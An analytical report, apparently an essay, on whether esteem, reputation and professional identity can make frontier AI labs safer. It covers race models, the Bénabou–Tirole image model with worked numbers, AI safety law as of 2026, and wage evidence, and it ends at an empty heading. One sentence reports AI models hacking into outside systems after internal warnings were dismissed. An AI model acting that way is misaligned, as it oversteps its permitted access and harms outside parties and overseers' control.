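# Can Social Esteem and Professional Prestige Steer Safety Behaviour at Frontier AI Labs?

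## What esteem is, and why money and law leave room for it

Social esteem is a good opinion of someone, based on the kind of person they seem to be. Philosophers and economists have long treated the desire for esteem as a motive distinct from the desire for money and the fear of punishment. Frank and Pettit, in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (2018), describe the invisible hand of the market, the iron hand of the law and an "intangible hand" of civil society, which works through what people think of one another and of themselves. This report examines whether esteem can make the companies building the most capable AI systems, and the people inside them, more careful than money and law already make them.

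A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples. Much of what the public knows about safety at these labs comes from two kinds of document that the labs write themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic released one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the model's tests and known risks. OpenAI released one for GPT-4 the same year.

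### Esteem, reputation and the people whose opinion counts

In Brennan and Pettit's (2004) account, an observer who notices someone's action or disposition immediately and spontaneously forms a judgement, without deciding to reward or punish. A favourable judgement is esteem. For example, a researcher at Google DeepMind has esteem when colleagues admire her for reporting a flaw in her own team's tests. An unfavourable judgement is disesteem, which an OpenAI manager would suffer if former classmates thought him reckless for dismissing a warning. People value esteem and dread disesteem for their own sake, not only for their consequences.

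Nobody can buy esteem, either. A lab can pay for advertising, but it cannot buy an observer's sincere good opinion. According to Brennan and Pettit in *The Economy of Esteem*, a person's share of esteem depends on their performance, the publicity it gets and how they present themselves, all relative to others. The comparison matters for AI because if every lab tests badly, the one that tests least badly may still win much admiration.

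Reputation differs from esteem, though people often confuse the two. It is what others expect of one's performance, and people value it for the business or jobs it brings. Anthropic has a reputation when a bank buys access to its models because it expects them to be reliable. Frank and Pettit hold that good deeds done to shape a reputation earn little esteem, because esteem goes to people who seem truly disposed to do the right thing even when it requires personal sacrifice. But one act can earn both. A candid system card may reassure a customer and impress a rival's scientists, and an outsider will struggle to tell which audience the company had in mind.

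A person's reference group is the people whose opinions they care about and against whom others compare them. For a safety researcher at Anthropic, it may be safety researchers at other labs and at universities, while for the chief executive it may be investors and the heads of rival companies. Esteem can push people towards developing AI faster if it comes from the wrong group.

Professions organise their reference group through shared training, a code of conduct and a body that can admit and expel members. AI development has no such body, so a researcher whom xAI dismisses for careless work can join another lab without a licence. A person can still have a professional identity, which means seeing oneself as a member of an occupation whose standards no employer can set aside. For example, an engineer at Meta with this identity might refuse a manager's request to approve an untested model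 because "engineers don't do that".

### The cost of slowing down alone

A company that invests in safety pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, in which private firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A lab that holds back a model for more tests also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

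Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled this argument formally in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, several firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows arrival. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the same total of industry resources produces a faster race and a higher chance that AGI, when it comes, causes a catastrophe.

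The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, achieving AGI is worth something to a firm on average. Above it, achieving AGI has negative expected value, and the firms race anyway. This sounds like a mistake, but some invented numbers show how it can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 50 whoever causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. The winner can expect

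0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2,

so even the winner would do better if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stands aside while a rival builds it can expect −0.2 × 50 = −10. Each firm prefers −2 to −10. Dziuda gave the short version in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: they race "because other firms are racing."

People in the industry describe their position in much the same way. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, Pacing the Frontier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the petition concedes that competitive pressure stops any single lab from slowing down by itself.

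Even in theory, the trap has exceptions. In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a first-mover advantage can lead to premature release, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

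*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to racing at full speed. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that current safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Faster safety progress, a greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing over racing. But when the risk grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The outcome then depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do, so secrecy matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

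The conclusions of these models depend on their assumptions. The Chicago model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that money spent on safety can't be spent on speed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the second assumption, or at least talks as if he does. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he said "Safety is how trust is earned" at the White House in September 2026. If customers reward safe products, ordinary reputation will give labs some reason to invest in safety, even without esteem.

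That requires customers to know which products are safe, and mostly they cannot. Outsiders see the model and the system card, but they do not see the tests the company decided not to run, the warning a manager overruled or the extra week a team asked for and did not get. Basu gives the example of a September 2026 New York Times investigation, which revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. The harm had already happened by the time the public could think less of anyone for it.

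The firms in the Chicago model care only about the prize and the catastrophe. The people who run real firms also care what others think of them. If a chief executive minds being thought reckless, racing is a little less attractive than the model assumes. Esteem might also make a promise to slow down easier to believe, since breaking it would be shameful as well as unprofitable. Both effects depend on other people being able to see what the firm does.

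### What the law requires in late 2026

*Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct* (2019) gives general reasons why law often fails to close the gap, though in principle it could: legislators may be unable to specify the bad behaviour, a specification can be a roadmap for other bad behaviour, and companies may have more money and skill than the enforcers. AI also develops quickly, so the systems a legislature had in mind may be out of date by the time it has written a detailed rule.

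The United States has no binding federal law on the safety of frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies may choose to give the government access to models before release. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke such a promise would risk little beyond its reputation.

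States have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these larger developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a model, they must report test results and the role of outside evaluators. They must not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects whistleblowers.

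The company, however, writes the framework and sets its own danger thresholds. It may change them if it publishes the revised framework with a justification within 30 days. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the act lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Moses (2026) objects in a forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, that California law sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The public also sees less than the state does, because companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests.

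New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Penalties are small compared with the money at stake. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

European law is stricter. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and help with weapons. The European Commission began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million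 or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the act states providers' duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail.

The law now punishes silence and false statements, and in Europe it can punish some failures of care. It still leaves much to the judgement of people inside the labs, such as how hard to look for a danger, when to believe a worrying result, and whether to ask for another month. Voluntary lab practices also tend to become law later, so a practice that labs adopt partly to look responsible can become the legal minimum for all of them. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice passed.

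### Three questions that need separate answers

It is easy to ask whether esteem "works" and get a muddled answer, because the word covers three claims.

One question is whether the wish for esteem changes what individuals do. An engineer, for example, might run an extra test because colleagues would think less of anyone who skipped it.

Another difficulty is that the engineer's extra test may turn up a problem and the company may release the model anyway. A firm has owners, budgets and rivals to consider, and it can replace employees whose scruples hurt the business too much. Frank and Pettit, who are sympathetic to the idea, concede that the challenges may be "considerable" in competitive commercial organisations. One of their remedies is to professionalise the people who act for the firm.

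The last question is whether the behaviour that earns esteem is safer. Observers can only admire what they notice, and a long system card is easier to notice than a good decision in a meeting. A lab seeking esteem could publish everything its admirers ask for and be no less dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on their long-term effectiveness is limited.

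No one has tested any of this directly at frontier labs. A proper test would raise the esteem that careful conduct earns at some labs, leave it unchanged at others, and compare the number of accidents. This isn't feasible because there are too few labs, they watch one another closely, and nobody can wait for the accidents that matter most to happen.

The available evidence is indirect. Economic theory can predict how people would behave if they wanted esteem, but it cannot measure how much AI developers want it. Experiments can separate the effects of esteem and money, though they usually involve modest stakes and people who have never trained a model. The published records of surgeons, hospitals and unsafe workplaces cover real professionals and injuries, but publication may drive away customers as well as embarrass people, which makes it hard to separate esteem from reputation. Engineering,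 physics and medicine offer long histories, but licensing bodies and courts have backed the codes of conduct of engineers and doctors. Surveys of AI developers reach the right people, but they record only what those people say about themselves.

The closest evidence is how the labs and their staff behaved up to late 2026, but it is also the hardest to interpret. New laws, public alarm and fiercer competition all came within months of each other, so wanting a good reputation is only one of several reasons a lab could have had for becoming more careful that autumn.

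## Theory: how the wish for esteem changes what people do

Norms seem to need enforcers, which once looked like a serious problem for anyone who hoped norms could restrain selfish behaviour. People litter because each would rather somebody else made the effort to keep the street clean. A norm against littering would help, but somebody has to watch the street and scold offenders, and each person would rather leave that to somebody else too. Several social theorists concluded that if self-interest can't solve a group's problem, norms can't either. By the same argument, a researcher at an AI lab who won't take the trouble to be careful seems unlikely to take the trouble to rebuke a careless colleague.

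Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, reply that enforcing a norm need not burden anyone, because observers form their judgements without trying. If the person they are watching knows this and cares, the judgement itself is a reward or a punishment. Suppose an OpenAI researcher presents a model's test results to twenty colleagues, having skipped the hardest test. Nobody comments, but she sees two of them glance at each other, and she runs the test next time.

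The wish for esteem does change small behaviours. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* cites a study of public washrooms in New York, in which about 35 percent of women washed their hands when alone and nearly 80 percent when somebody else was there. But washing one's hands takes half a minute, and delaying a model can cost a company a great deal. The study is evidence that the wish for esteem affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the effect is strong enough to make a company delay a model.

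### A limited supply of good opinion

Esteem gets harder to earn as more people seek it, because observers compare people with one another. If most dog owners clean up after their dogs, an owner gets little credit for doing so and a lot of contempt for not doing so. A person who tidies the pavement outside their house may win the whole street's admiration if hardly anyone else does it. For the same reason, honesty earns less esteem among monks than among politicians.

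Brennan and Pettit expect people to compete for this limited supply by behaving better, by getting more publicity for what they do, and by influencing how they are compared with others. Academics often do the third. A lecturer with few publications argues that teaching matters more, or asks to be compared only with people in the same small specialism. A lab that does badly on testing could likewise ask the public to judge it on the number of safety papers it publishes.

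When labs compete for esteem through their behaviour, they raise the standard that everyone has to meet, which is good if the behaviour is worth having. Competing through publicity can be pure waste, because if every lab doubles its spending on announcements about safety, each may end up with the same share of admiration as before.

Observers can also choose whose work to pay attention to, whom to praise publicly, and whom to associate with, even though they can't decide to think well of somebody. A Nobel laureate lends a project some of her standing by joining it, and takes that standing away by publicly leaving. Either act only works if she seems sincere. If the public learned that a lab had paid her to praise its safety work, her praise would do very little for the lab's reputation.

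### Does trying to impress people defeat itself?

The social theorist Jon Elster's well-known objection to all this is that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". If a manager delays a model so that people will call her responsible, and they can see that this is her reason, they learn that she wants admiration, not that she is responsible. They have no reason to expect her to delay the next model if nobody is watching.

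Brennan and Pettit answer that the objection applies only to some kinds of admiration. A pianist who is obviously showing off may still play brilliantly, and listeners who might find her immodest can still admire her playing. The problem arises with virtues such as honesty and kindness, where the motive is part of what people admire. Even there, most people don't hold a modest wish for approval against anyone. They would be more worried by someone who didn't care at all what others thought, and would call that person shameless.

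People can also seek esteem without seeming to, either by hiding their motive or by praising a group they belong to and sharing in its glory. An Anthropic employee who tells everyone how careful Anthropic is may seem loyal rather than vain. Seeking esteem through the group is a risk to safety because it rewards employees for defending their lab instead of finding fault with it.

Esteem can influence what people do even when they sincerely act for other reasons. A researcher may run thorough tests because she thinks they matter, without a thought for her image, but she might slowly stop if her colleagues no longer respected her for it. Brennan and Pettit call this the "virtual" pursuit of esteem, in which the desire for esteem stays in the background and affects her conduct only when she loses that esteem.

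*Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* adds three psychological points. People tend to explain what others do by their character, even when the situation explains it just as well, so they will often give an esteem-seeker the benefit of the doubt. Calculating how much esteem each act will win is tiring, so a sensible esteem-seeker makes a policy of behaving well instead. And someone who behaves well for long enough may come to care about good behaviour for its own sake, as Aristotle thought.

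The chapter acknowledges gaps in these replies. The first relies on observers being wrong, and the second fails once somebody points out a case where cheating is safe, such as pouring pesticide down one's own drain at midnight. Whether pretending to be good makes people good is an empirical question.

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole formalize Elster's worry. In their model, people differ in how much they care about doing good and about their image, and observers can't see either. Publicity gives everyone more reason to behave well, but it also makes observers more suspicious of good behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole find that the gain from publicity never vanishes, but at high levels it grows only with the cube root of the publicity, so doubling the gain takes eight times as much publicity. This supports Elster's view that displays of virtue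 lose some of their value, but not the stronger view, if he held it, that they lose all of it.

Charitable giving fits this picture. People tend to admire anonymous donors most, yet anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 percent of donations.

### When praise for the few becomes shame for the rest

The spread of recycling shows how esteem can support a behaviour from its beginnings until nearly everyone does it. When few households recycled, those that did stood out and earned praise, which may have encouraged others to copy them and governments to make recycling easier. As recycling became common, people stopped admiring it, which could have stalled its spread. By then, however, so many people recycled that those who didn't had begun to look bad, and avoiding shame replaced earning praise as the incentive.

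Frank and Pettit, who tell this story in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, call it somewhat speculative, and it is hard to separate the effect of shame from that of a free recycling bin. Still, the story raises the question of what happens to any new safety practice when it is too common to earn praise but not yet common enough for skipping it to cause shame.

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, give a precise answer. In a simplified form of their model, a person does the right thing if

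v − c + y + m × D(v*) ≥ 0.

The symbols mean the following:

- v is how much the person cares about doing the right thing. It varies from person to person, and others can't see it.
- c is what the act costs in time, effort or career prospects.
- y is any payment for acting, or any penalty that acting avoids.
- m is how much people care about what observers think of them. It rises when more people are watching and when they take the behaviour more seriously.
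- D(v*) is the average v of those who act minus the average v of those who don't.

The product m × D is the image pressure, or how much people gain in the eyes of others by acting. A person whose v equals the threshold v* is indifferent between acting and not acting, and only people with a higher v act. D and the set of people who act depend on each other, so they have to be worked out together.

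The table below gives D for an invented population. Its values of v follow a triangular distribution from 0 to 1, so they are most common near 0.5 and become steadily rarer towards either end.

| Share who act | Average v of those who act | Average v of those who don't | Gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 18% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 82% | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
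| 98% | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

When only 2 percent of people act, they must be unusually good, and they receive a lot of honour. The other 98 percent are ordinary, so nobody thinks badly of them. When 98 percent act, acting earns no honour, but the few who refuse must be unusually bad. At 50 percent, both choices are normal, so observers learn little about a person from either. Donating a kidney to a stranger belongs near the top of the table, and not mistreating one's children belongs near the bottom.

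This pattern depends on how values are distributed. The gap is smallest in the middle when most people have middling values and few have very high or very low ones, which Bénabou and Tirole consider the most natural case. If the distribution is also symmetric, the gap is smallest at exactly half. If a profession consisted mostly of the very careful and the very careless, image pressure would instead be strongest in the middle. Image pressure would also weaken if everyone were much alike, because observers would have less to find out.

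A norm that depends on shame can take a long time to recover from damage, because breaking it is less shameful once many people do. *Laws and Norms* cites work by Besley, Jensen and Persson on British local taxes, which 97 percent of people once paid. From 1990 to 1993 an unpopular poll tax replaced the property-based system, and evasion jumped to about 15 percent. The government brought back a property-based tax, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009.

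### A worked example

Suppose the people in the table are AI researchers, and the right thing to do is to run an extra safety test before a release. All the numbers are invented. For any threshold t of 0.5 or more, the share of researchers above it is 2 × (1 − t)². The test's cost to a researcher, minus any bonus, is c − y = 0.7.

If nobody cares about esteem, m is 0 and the image term disappears. Researchers then run the test only if v is at least 0.7. The share who do is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, or 18 percent.

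Now let m = 0.6, and try a threshold of 0.5. The researchers above it have an average v of 0.667 and those below it have an average of 0.333, so D is 0.333 and the image pressure is 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.2. For a researcher exactly at the threshold,

0.5 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.

The researcher at the threshold is indifferent between running the test and skipping it, so the threshold holds, and 50 percent of researchers run the test. Esteem has nearly tripled the number who run it, without changing anyone's values.

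But suppose their peers also admire speed. A researcher who runs the test now loses some admiration for being fast, which we can treat as an extra cost of 0.2. The old threshold fails, because 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.2. Researchers near the threshold drop out, and it rises until it reaches about 0.683, where D is about 0.361:

0.683 − 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.361 ≈ 0.

The share above this threshold is 2 × 0.317² ≈ 0.20, so only about 20 percent of researchers now run the test, hardly more than when nobody cared about esteem. They want esteem as much as before and still get some for being careful, but a fairly small amount of admiration for speed has cancelled almost all of the effect of that esteem. Real admiration for speed wouldn't be fixed at 0.2, since it would also depend on how many researchers were fast, but its effect would be in the same direction.

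When people care very strongly about their image, the same group may settle into a norm under which everyone acts or one under which nobody does, depending on what they expect of each other. In one example from Bénabou and Tirole, where strong values are more common than weak ones, this requires m to be above 6, ten times the figure used here. Labs with similar staff might therefore end up with very different norms, but it would be unwise to count on a lab suddenly switching from a bad norm to a good one.

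### What has to be in place

Observers must first agree on what good conduct is. If half of a lab's staff think asking for another month of tests is responsible and the other half think it is timid, a person who asks for it gains esteem among some colleagues and loses it among others.

They must also know that they agree, and groups are often wrong about this. Prentice and Miller found that American students overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking. When Schroeder and Prentice told students what their peers really thought, the students reported drinking less. Similarly, each researcher at a lab might believe that colleagues would despise a delay that most of them would privately respect.

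An anonymous survey could correct such a mistake, but people may not believe management's account of the results. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a well-meaning leader has reason to publish good news about a group's values and withhold bad news. Members who understand this will take silence as a sign that the news is bad.

Conduct also has to be visible. In the worked example without any admiration for speed, suppose colleagues notice only half of the extra tests. A researcher who runs one then has only a 50 percent chance of getting credit for it. A researcher who doesn't run one also looks less bad, because observers can't tell her from a careful colleague whose test they missed. The new threshold is about 0.61, and the share of careful researchers falls from 50 percent to about 30 percent.

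Good excuses have a similar effect. If a deadline often makes the test impossible, skipping it says little about anyone's character.

The introduction of postal voting in Switzerland shows how much visibility can matter. Voting became easier, but people could no longer see who had done their civic duty. Patricia Funk found that turnout did not rise overall and that it fell in small communities, where neighbours had presumably been most likely to notice who voted.

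Observers need to judge the person as well as see the act, and some evidence suggests they can. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* describes an experiment in which Robert Frank and others had strangers talk for thirty minutes and then play a game in which each could gain by betraying the other. Before playing, the strangers predicted each other's choices. About 26 percent of players betrayed their partner, so random predictions of betrayal would have been right about 26 percent of the time. The players' predictions of betrayal were right 57 percent of the time, which is far better than chance but still means that about four in ten were wrong.

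Finally, the person has to value the audience's opinion, and the audience has to admire safe behaviour. Nothing in the theory implies that it will. Thieves can earn the esteem of other thieves, and Brennan and Pettit give revenge as an example of a norm that esteem sustains although it may do a group more harm than good.

### How payment can weaken esteem

If esteem isn't enough, a lab could add a bonus for careful work. But the two motives don't always add up, because payments or penalties can weaken moral or social motives, an effect called crowding out.

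Bénabou and Tirole explain how a bonus can reduce the behaviour it rewards. Without a bonus, a researcher who reports a flaw in her own work shows observers that she cares about safety. Once the lab pays for such reports, some people will make them for the money. Observers then see a report as weaker evidence that the reporter cares about safety and stronger evidence that she wants money, so she earns less esteem for it. If that loss outweighs the bonus, the lab will get fewer reports than when it paid nothing. This can happen only if people differ in how much they want money as well as in how much they care about safety.

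Payments can do particular harm around the amount at which an act becomes profitable, because an act that is a sacrifice below that amount can look like greed above it. The amount may be close to zero for someone with an hour to spare in a laboratory experiment, but it could be large for a highly paid AI researcher, whose time is worth a lot.

Even if everyone likes money equally, a payment changes how many people act, and therefore how much honour or shame they receive. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.2 for running the test lowers the threshold from 0.683 back to 0.5 for researchers whose peers admire speed. The drop of 0.183 is slightly less than the bonus because running the test becomes more common and so brings less honour.

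Another bonus of 0.2 lowers the threshold to about 0.276. The drop of 0.224 is larger than the bonus because those who still skip the test face growing shame. About 85 percent now run the test. Economists call this second effect crowding in. It suggests that bonuses and fines work best for basic duties that most people already perform, and worst for rare acts of courage such as resigning in protest.

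People also infer the rule-maker's beliefs from the rules. They might take a heavy fine for hiding test results as a sign that hiding them is common, which would make it less shameful, or that it is very dangerous, which would give conscientious people a stronger reason not to do it. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a well-informed authority should set milder penalties when it wants to convey that most people already behave well, and tougher ones when it wants to convey that the harm is large.

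*Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* argues that esteem may be less likely than money to drive out good motives, because people who seek esteem do best when they don't think about it. This is plausible for quiet respect among colleagues, but less so for prizes and public rankings, which keep people aware of the reward.

### Winners and losers

One person's gain in esteem is largely another's loss. In the worked example, the researchers' average v is 0.5 whatever they do, so observers who reason correctly must estimate an average of 0.5 across the whole group. When the share who run the test rises from 18 to 50 percent, observers' estimate of those who run it falls from 0.80 to 0.67, because the group now includes less devoted people. Their estimate of those who don't run it also falls, from 0.43 to 0.33. Only the researchers who switched gain esteem, though the public benefits from the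 extra tests.

*Laws and Norms* therefore recommends subtracting a "reputation tax" from any subsidy for good behaviour, because part of people's reward is esteem, which they gain at their neighbours' expense. It argues that too much money goes into visible goods such as hybrid cars and solar panels, and too little into insulation, which neighbours can't see. Safety work also varies in visibility. A famous researcher can put her name on a new method for detecting deception, while hardly anyone outside the lab will hear of the engineer who spent a month repairing the lab's monitoring logs.

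The gains and losses balance exactly on the assumption that each improvement in image is worth the same to everyone. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments on exercise and charity that public recognition motivated people, but that high performers gained from it and low performers suffered. *Laws and Norms* cites this work as evidence that a step down in image can hurt more than a step up pleases, so a group competing for esteem may lose overall.

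Brennan and Pettit expect some people who are losing a competition for esteem to move to activities where esteem is easier to get. For example, a researcher who can't stand out for being careful might try to earn esteem by working fast.

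## Theory: why companies are harder to move than people

A researcher can run an extra test, but her company decides whether to release the model. Frank and Pettit think an organisation can seek esteem much as a person does. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* gives the example of medieval monasteries under the Rule of St Benedict, which required them to take in travellers. An individual monk might have resented the guests, but the rule still made the monastery hospitable. If ridicule for their generosity would have led the monks to change the rule, then their neighbours' good opinion was helping to keep it in place, even if nobody in the monastery mentioned it.

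Frank and Pettit are much less confident about companies. Unlike a monastery that helps travellers, a company has shareholders, and competitors can take its customers while it is helping others.

### What customers pay for

Companies, like people, can want a reputation for the business it brings or esteem for its own sake. One April, one of the two authors agreed on a price for a house with a builder who cared about esteem. By May the builder had sold identical houses for much more, and he suggested raising the price. When the buyer reminded him of their agreement, he kept to it because he had always boasted that he never went back on a handshake.

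Reputation is enough to make companies offer good products at low prices, because customers go elsewhere if they don't. It does much less for everyone else. In Frank and Pettit's example, a driver may dislike the pollution from a tyre factory, but her purchase makes almost no difference to the air, so she buys the factory's tyres if they are a little cheaper. Frank and Pettit see the same problem with getting companies to pay their full taxes, protect their workers and stay out of private deals with politicians. They also include hidden dangers to customers, since a customer can't reward a company for removing a danger she never hears about.

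Share prices show a similar divide. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 penalties that Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange announced between 2001 and 2011, where investors learned of the offence and the fine on the same day. When a company had harmed its customers or investors, its share price fell by an average of 2.62 percent over three days. When it had harmed other people, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, the price did not change significantly. On average the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine, so reputation can strongly deter companies, but apparently only from harming people who do business with them. Only 14 of the cases involved harm to outsiders, but most earlier research had similar results.

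Some customers do pay for other people's benefit. Patagonia charges more for its clothes to cover the cost of making them in environmentally friendly ways, and it has been consistently profitable. Frank and Pettit's other example, the restaurant chain Chipotle, is weaker. It pays more for meat from animals raised without hormones or antibiotics, but its customers may value this for the sake of their own health.

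The safety measures that help an AI lab's sales are those that protect the customer. A bank wants a model that follows instructions, keeps client data private and resists outsiders who try to take control of it. The bank gains very little from a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or from close monitoring of models that the lab uses only internally. A model that refuses dangerous requests in biology may even annoy customers, because it will sometimes refuse harmless ones. Security against theft falls in between. The lab has its own reasons to protect a valuable model, but it would bear only part of the harm if a thief used the model in an attack. A catastrophe would hurt customers too, but most of the harm would fall on others, so each customer has little reason to pay more to prevent it.

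### Obstacles inside the company

Esteem can work on a company as it might have worked on the monastery only if the board adopts a fairly inflexible rule and the executives follow it without asking each time whether doing so still benefits the company. The rule can allow exceptions when the cost is plainly too high, which Frank and Pettit compare to red lights going on.

Boards have good reason to avoid such rules. They usually aim to maximise shareholder value within the law, and a strict rule will sooner or later cost shareholders money. Tighter laws only partly solve this, because directors who don't accept a law's purpose will look for loopholes. The problem is worse for a lab in a race, because a rule that costs it little money while it is far ahead could cost it a lot once a rival catches up. A lab whose charter lets directors weigh the public good against profit has more freedom, though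 it still has to raise money.

Even if the board adopts the rule, executives can argue that today's case is an exception. A person who breaks a rule for his own benefit looks selfish, but an executive who wants to break one for the company's benefit doesn't, because he can say he is only doing his duty. He also shows his colleagues that he is committed to the company's success, the one thing they certainly share. His argument can therefore earn him esteem at work, even though it would make outsiders think badly of him.

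Writing about politicians in the eighteenth century, Hume called honour "a great check upon mankind" in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, but thought it much weaker when many people act together, since a man can count on his own party's approval for whatever serves the party and soon learns to despise his opponents' complaints. He added that in a voting body, self-interest only has to sway the majority for the whole body to act as if none of its members cared about the public. A lab's release committee could likewise include two very conscientious people and still vote five to two for a reckless release.

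AI labs may face an extra temptation to compromise on safety. Employees who sincerely believe their own lab is the most responsible can see beating its rivals as a service to humanity. An executive who wants to skip a test then looks public-spirited as well as loyal, and anyone who objects seems to be helping a worse company win.

Hume thought that private interest, as well as honour, kept the House of Commons from seizing all the power it could. The Crown had offices to give away, and the members who wanted one, together with the honest members, were enough to hold the House back. Companies might also behave better if individuals had a private reason to resist what their group wants, and the job market may provide one.

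### Can responsible companies pay less?

Someone who wants to be proud of her employer may accept lower pay to work for a responsible one. Frank and Pettit think the resulting saving on wages is the most important way responsible companies survive against competitors with lower costs. Their main evidence is that, in a large sample of recent college graduates, those in the most socially responsible jobs earned less than half as much as those in the least responsible.

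*Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011) describes Frank's method. Recent Cornell graduates reported their salaries, employers and types of job, and a separate group of Cornell students rated the employers and jobs for social responsibility. Frank then adjusted for the graduates' sex, courses and grades. In *What price the moral high ground?*, Frank writes that even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than the measures of education and skill that economists normally use.

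But people who choose such jobs differ from people who don't, in ways that grades may not capture. A graduate who joins a charity may be less ambitious than one who joins a tobacco company, or want shorter hours, and so might have earned less in any job. Schneider, Brun and Weber warn in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024) that unobserved differences between workers or jobs could produce correlations like Frank's.

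Studies with better data find much smaller gaps. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2023) used Swedish pay records and ability tests from military enlistment to compare similar workers in the same occupation. It found that the greenest companies in a sector paid 2 to 4 percent less, and that the greenest sectors paid 9 to 15 percent less. Pay also tended to fall when workers moved to a greener sector, including when a bankruptcy or mass layoff had forced them to leave their old job. A company's wages rose by about 6.5 percent in the year after bad news about its social or environmental record.

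Nyborg and Zhang's study covered more than 100,000 Norwegian employees. Men earned about 18 percent less, and women about 6 percent less, at a company with the highest possible score for responsibility than at one with the lowest. Only people who had named a company as one of their ideal employers scored it, so the scores may not reflect what other workers thought.

Schneider and colleagues avoided some of these problems by creating small job markets in a laboratory, where participants named the lowest wage they would accept for a task. In one version, the task involved making a dishonest statement and reducing a donation to a good cause. In another, the task was almost identical but harmless. Wages for the dishonest task stayed higher, and the least scrupulous participants were the most likely to do it.

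In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of jobs, so that anyone who refused the harmful task left it to somebody else. Anyone who took it could give up some money to reduce the harm. Scrupulous participants still tended to refuse the task. If AI researchers behave similarly, a lab with a bad reputation will have to pay more and will also lose the people most likely to object to a careless release. People doing the harmful task paid to reduce the harm more often than people doing a helpful task paid to increase the good. This is somewhat reassuring, but Schneider and colleagues did not expect the result and cannot fully explain it.

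The wage argument therefore has some support, but a saving of a few percent is small compared with the reward for building AGI first. A responsible lab could also spend the saving on faster development. Recruitment may matter more than pay. Schneider and colleagues mention that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and a lab can't easily use money to fix a shortage of the few people who know how to train its models.

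### Four remedies

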